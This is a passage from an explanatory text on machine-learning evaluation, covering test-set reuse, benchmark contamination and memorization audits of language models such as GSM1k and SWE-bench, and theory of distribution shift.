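The models' ranking hardly changed, and a straight line predicts accuracy on the new test sets well from accuracy on the old ones. The slope is 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet, so a CIFAR-10 model with a five-point lead on the old test leads by about 8.5 points on the new one.

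### Harder images or tuned models

If researchers had mainly been tuning their models to the old test images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because they had gone through more rounds of tuning. The slopes would then be below 1. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images are slightly harder and that distribution shift caused most of the drop.

They illustrate this with a simple model of difficulty. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy on the whole test set is then

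$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Raising the average difficulty lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) by the same amount for every classifier. On CIFAR-10, a reduction of 0.45 takes the best model from 98.4% to 95.5%, a drop of about three points, and the random features model from 85.6% to 73.0%, a drop of more than twelve. Both results match the observed accuracies almost exactly.

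The fit also weakens their claim that slopes above 1 are a sign that more accurate models are more robust. Harder images produce such slopes by themselves, because models near 100% accuracy lose fewer points when images get harder. On ImageNet, the reduction is slightly larger for PNASNet (0.36) than for AlexNet (0.31). The difference amounts to about 1.5 points of accuracy for PNASNet, and could come from tuning or from a wider spread of difficulty in the new images.

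Recht and colleagues also tested how much the choice of images matters. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates, using photographs that more workers had selected. In the main set, the average selection frequency was 0.73, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. In the second set, the frequency was 0.85 and accuracy was 3.2 points lower. In the third, which used the most popular photographs, the frequency was 0.93 and accuracy was 2.1 points higher. The labels were correct in all three sets, so a detail of the selection procedure changed accuracy by about 14 points.

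The original test images had an average selection frequency of 0.71. By that measure the main new set was no harder, yet accuracy on it fell by almost 12 points. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) attribute most of the drop to noise in the selection frequencies.

Suppose, for example, that workers select clear photographs 80% of the time and poor ones 50% of the time. Clear photographs make up 80% of the original test set but only 40% of the new candidates, since many search results barely match the query. Among photographs that exactly seven of ten workers selected, 13% of the originals are poor, compared with 47% of the new candidates. Matching the two sets by measured selection frequency therefore makes the new set harder. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that correcting for this bias leaves only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point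 drop unexplained.

Their result supports the view that the new images are harder for the models, but it undercuts the conclusion that classifiers lose over ten percentage points of accuracy on practically identical data. The new images may not be harder for people. In a small test on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for the models as on the original ones.

Neither study rules out an adaptivity gap that is the same for every model. Such a gap would lower all the scores without changing the ranking or flattening the slope. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and note that testing for it requires a second test set from exactly the same source.

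### Kaggle competitions and deliberate tuning

On Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, participants submit predictions for all the test cases, and Kaggle scores them separately on a public part and a private part. The public score appears on a leaderboard during the competition, while the private score stays hidden until the end and determines the winner. Kaggle normally splits the cases at random, so the difference between the two scores estimates the adaptivity gap without any effect from distribution shift.

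*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited machine learning competitions as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested this on data from 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of such overfitting. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores differed on average by no more than two percentage points, and the difference was negative about as often as positive.

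Five competitions had larger differences. In one, the organizers had not split the cases at random. Another had recordings from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private part with between 90 and 209 cases. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

The top 10% of submissions showed traces of overfitting. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, which drew 24,532 submissions, the leaders' public scores were about one point too high. Statistical tests also found more large gaps than random splits should produce, especially among the top submissions. With hundreds of thousands of test cases, however, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The tests also did not account for the fact that chance affects similar submissions in similar ways.

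In an October 2026 experiment, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured the effect of deliberately choosing models by test score (*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*). They trained 36,000 models on five data sets. In each run, they trained 30 models with different random settings, such as the learning rate, then picked the one with the highest validation score and the one with the highest test score. On CIFAR-10, picking by test score raised the reported accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, and the two picks were the same model in almost half the runs. The advantage disappeared on the new CIFAR-10 images from Recht and colleagues.

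The gain was larger on small data sets. It was 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The ranking there barely changed as long as everyone tuned on the same data, and Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should be able to admit openly to tuning on the test set. But the comparison is unfair if only one team does it. On their MRPC figures, the language model BERT would move from seventh place to fifth if only its developers tuned on the test set.

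Random search is also a mild form of adaptation, because each try ignores the earlier scores. The experiment covers only one search, whereas thousands of research groups have tuned models on CIFAR-10. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from overfitting to validation scores in about 60% of searches and some harm in the rest.

### New arithmetic problems for language models

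The image classifiers in these studies were trained on a known training set, whereas language models train on text from the internet, which may include the test questions and their answers. Contamination, as well as tuning, can therefore inflate language models' scores.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modeled on GSM8k, a public 2021 benchmark of school arithmetic. People wrote the new problems without help from language models. The researchers matched the two sets on estimated number of steps and answer size, and kept the new problems private during the study.

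The new problems closely matched those in GSM8k. People asked to find the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, before GSM8k was published, did about equally badly on both sets.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Change in points |
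|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 |

Score changes of less than about three points could easily be due to chance. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did about equally well on both sets. Even the models that dropped most could solve many problems they had never seen, so they had learned some arithmetic even though their scores on the old problems were inflated.

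To look for memorization, Zhang, Da and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to the text of the GSM8k test questions. Models that gave this text a higher probability tended to have larger drops in accuracy. The body of the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03), but the abstract reports 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would imply a correlation of 0.6. The lower value fits better with the Kendall correlation of 0.29, another measure of rank agreement that they report. If the correlation is 0.36, signs of memorization account for only a small part of the differences between models.

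Leaked questions don't fully explain the drops in score. Llemma's score barely dropped, even though its training data contained a few GSM8k problems. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, but it assigned the test questions a relatively low probability. Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that its training procedure indirectly passed on information about correct solutions. Developers can also inflate a score by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

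These results are for models from 2024 and earlier. School arithmetic tests no longer distinguish the best models from one another, so evidence on newer models has to come from other tests.

### Do rankings outlast scores?

Models were less accurate on the rebuilt image tests but kept their ranking. Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the Kaggle study who published a book on benchmarks in 2026, generalizes from this pattern in an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because accuracies don't carry over even between similar data sets. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." He means that researchers ignored the statistical rule to lock test sets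 away, and the field progressed anyway.

His most striking example is ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era networks on it from scratch, the networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is evidence about network designs, since each network was trained on the new data. The section on controlled changes of data covers how finished models rank on unfamiliar data without retraining.

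Hardt himself expects rankings to be less stable for language models. Nobody outside the companies knows what each model trained on, so a worse model may score higher because its developers prepared it better for the test. In the GSM1k study, for example, Math-Shepherd was 2.9 points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash on the old problems and 8.1 points behind on the new ones.

His remedy is to give every model the same preparation before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a version that uses a round of reinforcement learning at test time and needs no task-specific training data. Models ranked differently on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8k and MathQA before this preparation, but their rankings were much more alike afterwards.

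Rewording test questions can also change how models rank. *Position* (2025) tested seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on naturally reworded benchmark questions. Depending on the model and the task, performance on a new wording differed from the benchmark estimate by an average of 10 to 50 points. On one task, smaller models beat larger ones from the same family on the original questions but lost to them on the reworded ones.

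Recent language models can still rank similarly on a benchmark and on real cases. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the effects of changes in a company. Across 12 models, the benchmark ranking correlated at 0.92 with the ranking on real changes, and the model that ranked higher on the benchmark was the better forecaster in 89% of pairs. But the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and the differences between the models' scores on real changes were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The benchmark seems to rank the models well, but the differences between them may be small in practice.

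Many language-model benchmarks combine results from different tasks into a single ranking, much as an election combines voters' preferences. Hardt points out that adding a weak model to such a ranking can change the order of the top models, even though their answers stay the same.

Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a model is ready for deployment. A stable ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two network designs, but someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know how often it will be wrong. PNASNet was still among the best three on the new ImageNet images, but its error rate had risen from 17% to 28%.

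### Problems with no known answer

When one of the strongest models gets a low score, flaws in the test may be more to blame than the model's ability. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed questions, official answers and grading on six physics benchmarks. Ambiguous questions, wrong official answers or faulty grading accounted for most of the reviewed answers that had been marked wrong. After corrections, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general benchmark. The corrected score covers only the questions the physicists kept, so part of the increase may come from a change in the mix of questions.

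Corrected questions can still leak into training data. One precaution is to test a model on questions written after its training data ends, which also helps expose the leaked coding tasks covered in the next section. But a new question may closely resemble an old one, and the model can then do well by recalling the old solution.

Open research problems are a stricter test, because there is no solution to recall. In mathematics, researchers can also check a proof without an official answer. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each.

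A system that only stored its training data, like the lookup table for spam, would have solved none of these problems. Contamination could explain a solution only where a problem listed as open already had an overlooked solution in print. The model probably relied on many memorized theorems and techniques, but it had to combine them into arguments that nobody had written down. This is a demanding kind of generalization, since human mathematicians had failed to solve the problems.

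The results give little information about reliability. The model solved or made partial progress on 372 problems, about 9% of those posed. That percentage is not an estimate of accuracy on other work, because open problems are not a random sample of users' questions. The number of successes also doesn't show how often the model produced a convincing but wrong proof for one of the other problems.

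OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project (2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, reported that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. Even a 9% success rate is valuable where such a check exists, because users can discard the failures. A doctor or lawyer who asks a model for advice usually has no equivalent way to catch a wrong answer.

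## Audits of generative models for stored data and leaked test questions

A language model can reproduce parts of its training text even when its loss on that text is almost the same as its loss on new text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. A novel of 100,000 tokens would be one part in 150 million of that training text. If the model memorized the novel and its loss on it fell from 2 nats per token to zero, its average training loss would fall by only about 0.00000001 nats per token.

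Auditors test generative models for verbatim memorization, the storage of passages that a model can reproduce word for word or nearly so. Label memorization, by contrast, concerns only the answer to an example. Verbatim memorization raises privacy and copyright questions, and it can also spoil a benchmark if the stored text includes the test questions.

### Testing a single passage

The usual test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether its most likely continuation matches the other 50 exactly. In ordinary use, however, models often draw each token at random according to its probability, so a passage may come out in one attempt and not in the next. A finer test computes the probability of the exact continuation:

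$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(\text{token}_t \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{t-1})$$

One pass through the model gives the probabilities of all 50 tokens, so auditors don't have to generate any text. For ordinary prose, the product of these probabilities, p, is tiny. Even if the model gave every token a probability of 90%, p would be only 0.5%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as memorized if p is at least 0.1%, which takes an average of about 87% per token. They checked the test on a 2025 novel published after the cutoff for Llama 3.1's training data. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had a p as high as one in a quadrillion.

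Short passages need more care because a good model can guess them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, with 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. When the continuation was ten tokens long, the model reproduced 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones. Predictable text therefore explains roughly a quarter of the matches that a study without the new passages would have counted as memorization. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match among the new passages was text the model had seen elsewhere.

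### Repetition, model size and prompt length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested how often the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters, could exactly complete passages from their own training data. The share completed exactly rose by about 19 percentage points with every tenfold increase in model size. It also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and with the length of the prompt. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

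These percentages are high because the researchers chose many passages with hundreds of copies. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the whole training set. To test whether larger models were simply better at guessing, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

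*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) confirms the trends for repetition and model size. It also finds that, among passages with few copies, models memorize structurally simple ones more often. Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates from the training data, but Carlini and colleagues found that models still memorized some passages with only a few copies.

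### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues measured the total capacity of small language models by training them on random strings, which leave nothing to learn except the strings themselves. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits per token, or 704 in total. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode each string using the model, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gives it. They subtracted this number from 704 and added up the differences over all strings to get the amount stored. This amount grew with the size of the data set and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

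Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits held no data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a lower figure, about 0.78 bits per parameter, using random labels and another kind of transformer. There too, the amount stored grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Both figures are lower limits, since the models might have stored more with longer or better training.

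When a model compresses real text, part of the saving comes from general knowledge of the language. Morris and colleagues therefore counted only the savings beyond those of a reference model trained on far more text. This excess grew with the size of the data set until the data no longer fitted into the model, then shrank. Test loss peaked near the same point, as in double descent.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. That averages 0.002 bits per token over 15 trillion training tokens, so the model can't have stored more than a small fraction of its training text. But it need not store the same share of every text. If a 100,000-token novel takes 3 bits per token to encode without memorization, storing all of it takes 300,000 bits, or about 0.001% of the model's capacity.

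Duplication explains why studies seem to disagree about how serious memorization is. When Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates and used enough data, their models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. Famous books are different because the internet is full of copies and quotations of them.

### Books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized, on average, about 0.6% of random passages from the collection, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

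The table shows how much of each of two books lies in passages that the model would continue word for word with at least the given probability. All three models' training data included Books3.

| Model | Book | Probability of 1% or more | Probability of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
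| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Most of the 200 books had results similar to those for *Sandman Slim*. The researchers picked half of the titles by hand, including some popular ones, so the results don't estimate how much of the whole collection a model has stored. The results also depend on prompt length. Prompts of 50 tokens extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and prompts of 800 tokens extracted nearly 80%. The team also got this model to generate a near-exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book.

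The 0.1% threshold is conservative, and Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues replaced it with one measured separately for each book. They took a recent book by the same author that could not have been in the model's training data, removed its quotations from older works, and set the threshold at the highest probability the model gave any remaining passage. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. The threshold was extremely low, about 10⁻²¹, and a single comparison book can't show how often the method is wrong. But even with a threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeded it.

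Very little of this text would appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce, so the researchers propose calling text "extractable" only if it appears within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was recoverable word for word. Commercial systems have safeguards against reciting training data, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered large parts of some books from commercial models, although most of their experiments with eleven in-copyright books yielded 10% or less.

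### When image generators start to copy

Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and create new ones by starting from pure noise. A model with the lowest possible training loss would return only training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, explain why this rarely happens. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of faces. Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs there were, while copying began only after about 300 steps per photograph. That is 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000, so more data leaves more time to stop before copying starts. The delay remained when every step used the whole training set, so it isn't just a result of seeing each photograph less often. Loss on held-out photographs began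 to rise before copies appeared, which gives developers a warning. Memorization can also be detected without exact copies. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, found that the difference between a generator's error on training images and on held-out ones grows with training time and model size and shrinks with more data, whether or not any generated image is a copy.

### How a leak changes a test score

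Contamination turns a test score partly into a training score. If a share c of the questions has leaked,

$$\text{score} = c \cdot a_{\text{leaked}} + (1-c)\cdot a_{\text{new}}$$

where the two values of a are the model's accuracies on leaked and on new questions. Suppose 30% of the questions have leaked and the model answers 95% of those correctly but only 50% of the rest. Its score is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50% = 63.5%. If the leaked questions are no easier than the others, the leak has added 13.5 percentage points.

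The same leak would add only 1.5 points for a model that answers 90% of new questions correctly, because it would have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway. A leak that every model shares therefore narrows the differences between their scores but doesn't necessarily change their order. If only the weaker model has seen the questions, its score of 63.5% can beat the 60% that a stronger model earns without having seen them.

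Developers can look for leaks by searching the training data for the test questions. *HRM-Text* (2026), a report on two small language models, searches for shared runs of 13 or 20 tokens. It labels a question "clean" if less than 20% of it matches the training data and "dirty" if at least 80% does. This kind of search misses reworded or translated questions. When a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders have to test whether the model can recite the questions, or compare its accuracy on the originals with its accuracy on reworded or new ones, as the GSM1k study did for arithmetic.

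### Planting test questions on purpose

Researchers have deliberately leaked test questions into training data to measure how much this raises scores. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to the scores. At around 100 copies, the models solved nearly every problem. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them.

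For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, far more than an accidental leak would in a collection of trillions of tokens. Adding fresh text also weakened the effect. But larger models memorize from fewer copies, so the threshold of 100 may not apply to them. The test with reworded problems can't show whether a more capable model would learn something useful from leaked solutions, because the models tested were so small that they solved almost no reworded problems even without a leak.

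Leaks lowered the loss before they raised the score. The researchers estimated that a single copy of the test text brought most models' loss on it below the level that unlimited training on clean data would reach. The score changed later because the model has to produce a whole solution without straying from the stored text. Choosing tokens at random makes straying more likely. At the usual setting, it cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for models with little or no contamination.

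Late in training, a leak needs less text to raise scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. With 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks, it averaged 53.3%. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2%, so the leak brought more than half of the improvement that 80 times as much clean data did. The gains from leaks may have a limit, though. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that was openly trained on benchmark questions in the final stage. It matched the leading models it was compared with but did not drastically exceed them.

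Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used planted leaks to calibrate a detection method. They analyzed 74 models that other researchers had fine-tuned on benchmark data, most of them on the test questions, and compared accuracy on the original questions with accuracy on reworded versions. Models fine-tuned on the test questions scored 18.7 points higher on the originals than on the reworded versions, after subtracting the clean starting model's gap. Models trained only on the benchmark's official training questions showed no such advantage.

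For 47 public models from 2024 and earlier, the original and reworded questions gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination mostly inflates all scores alike. The stable ranking suggests that any inflation was similar across models, but it isn't evidence of inflation, since it would look the same without any. The largest exception they found was an advantage of 16.4 points on GSM8K for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat. Rewording can also miss contamination. Models that had trained on the reworded questions showed no sign of it until the researchers compared them on newly written ones.

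### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

Leaked test questions can mislead research on training methods, and one family of public models is an example. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of the text of mathematics problems and counted how often the models completed the rest exactly.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
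| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen completed problems from the older tests but none from the two 2025 tests. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems with 40% of each question missing, while Llama answered 2.4%. On the truncated LiveMathBench problems, Qwen's accuracy was only 2%. General skill in mathematics can't explain this pattern, because it doesn't enable a model to recover the missing part of a question.

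The finding is relevant to a puzzling result in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Several groups had reported that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this, and found that random rewards did little for Llama or made it worse. They then generated arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen, and on these only correct rewards led to steady improvement.

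They conclude that random rewards helped Qwen retrieve stored answers. The leak is well established, but this explanation is less certain. The new problems were long calculations, unlike the competition problems in MATH-500, so the comparison changed the type of task as well as removing the leak. Part of the improvement on MATH-500 also came from Qwen getting used to the prompt format. Still, if a training method improves scores only on a leaked test, those scores don't show that it teaches mathematics.

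### Two audits of a coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code, and hidden tests from the original project check whether the change works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after experts had filtered out unsuitable tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

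One reason was leakage. An automated interviewer questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and each model reproduced the original programmers' fixes or exact details of the task descriptions for at least some tasks. OpenAI did not report how many, so the audit shows that the benchmark leaked but gives no value for c in the formula above.

The other reason was broken tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many tests rejected correct solutions for lacking a detail that wasn't in the task description, such as a particular function name. The auditors chose tasks that models often failed, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks they found make up 16.4% of its 500 tasks. A model that solved every other task and none of these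 would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

Broken tests of this kind lower scores, while leaks raise them. Leaks can also help a model pass broken tests, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the function name that the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included a memorized detail about which version of the software had introduced it. On such tasks, a higher score can reflect more memorization instead of better programming.

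OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, with longer and more realistic tasks. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in July 2026 according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, while experienced engineers flagged 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

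This second audit looked for broken tasks, not leaks. Some of the faults could raise scores, because certain tests checked too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers counted only 65.9% of the tasks as sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 14.4% of the tasks even though they were broken. Insufficient testing was the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, so the model must have passed at least 5% despite some other main fault, such as a missing or misleading instruction. It may have inferred the missing requirement from the surrounding code or reproduced the original fix from its training data.

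The starting score of 23.3% on SWE-Bench Pro was more than 50 points below the leading scores on SWE-bench Verified. The newer tasks were longer and harder and had faults of their own, so even a model that had memorized neither benchmark would have scored lower on them. The difference therefore doesn't measure the effect of the leak, which would require new tasks of the same difficulty as the old ones. The later rise to 80.3% could reflect better programming, new leaks or both.

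OpenAI's earlier check found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But by April 2026, Ganhotra points out, the company was adding a note about evidence of memorization to its own score on the benchmark. He argues that every published score should come with the results of such checks and a second score on the cleaner tasks. OpenAI has not released its verdicts on individual SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate any model's score without the broken tasks.

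## Controlled studies of models on changed data

A private test set with correct answers avoids leaks and grading faults, but it doesn't measure the error that distribution shift adds in deployment. Researchers measure that error by altering test data, or by training a model on data from some hospitals, cameras or users and testing it on data from others.

### Three kinds of shift

The probability of an input x together with its label y factors in two ways:

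$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

Covariate shift changes P(x), the distribution of inputs, but not P(y|x). When students use a spam filter trained on office mail, the topics change, but whether a given message counts as spam does not. A perfect filter would be just as accurate, but a real one may have learned little about the topics that are now common.

Label shift changes the class frequencies, P(y), but not P(x|y). Suppose the word rule misses 12% of spam and discards 2% of legitimate mail. When 30% of mail is spam, its overall error is 5%. If spam rises to 60%, the error rises to 8%, even though the rule's error rate on each kind of email is unchanged. If spam instead falls to 3%, the error drops to 2.3%, but 42% of the emails it discards are legitimate, compared with 5% when spam was 30% of mail.

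Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the relation between input and answer. If spammers start copying the wording of delivery notices, text that used to indicate legitimate mail now indicates spam. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, notes that attackers may cause this kind of shift on purpose to avoid detection.

### A bound on deployment error

The usual bounds on generalization error assume a single source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved one for two sources. For two-class problems and every model f in a class H,

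$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(P,Q) + \lambda$$

The first term is the error on the training source. The second is half a divergence between the two sources, which is the largest change in how often any two models in H disagree:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}d(P,Q) = \sup_{h,h'\in H}\left|\Pr_P[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_Q[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\right|$$

The last term, λ, is the combined error R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*), where h* is the model in H that minimizes this sum.

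The bound is the sum of three inequalities. Wherever f is wrong on the new source Q, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on Q. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on P. On P they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most R_P(f) + R_P(h*) of the time.

Developers can estimate the divergence without task labels by mixing equal numbers of inputs from both sources and training a classifier to tell which source each came from. If the best classifier of the relevant kind has an error rate e, then ½d is 1 − 2e. This is zero if no classifier beats guessing and 1 if a classifier can always tell the sources apart, in which case the bound is uninformative. This is a serious limitation for large networks, which can often distinguish two sources by details unrelated to the task.

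Developers can't check the term λ this way, because R_Q(h) depends on labels from the new source. If they have only unlabeled data from that source, they must assume that some model in their class would do well on both sources. Concept shift can make this assumption false even if the inputs look exactly as they did before.

### A shortcut that wins the ordinary test

Suppose a model sorts images into two equally common classes. In both the training and test data, colour agrees with the label in 95% of images and shape in 90%, and their errors are independent. In deployment, colour agrees with the label in only 5% of images.

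| Model relies on | Accuracy on the held-out test | Accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 95% | 5% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% |

A developer who picks the model with the higher test score picks the one that relies on colour, and a larger test set only makes that choice look more certain. Letting the model use both features doesn't help, because colour is right 68% of the time when they conflict in the training data. The most accurate rule on that data therefore always follows colour.

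Suppose H contains just these two models. They disagree on 14% of the original images and 86% of the new ones, so ½d is 72 points. The shape model has the lowest combined error, with 10% on each source, so λ is 20 points. The bound for the colour model is 5 + 72 + 20 = 97%, close to its actual error of 95%. The bound for the shape model is 10 + 72 + 20 = 102%, which is vacuous, although its actual error is 10%.

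The divergence therefore shows that something has changed, but not which model still works. If the link between shape and label had reversed instead, and colour had stayed reliable, the new images would contain exactly the same combinations of colour and shape. Only labels from the new source can distinguish the two cases.

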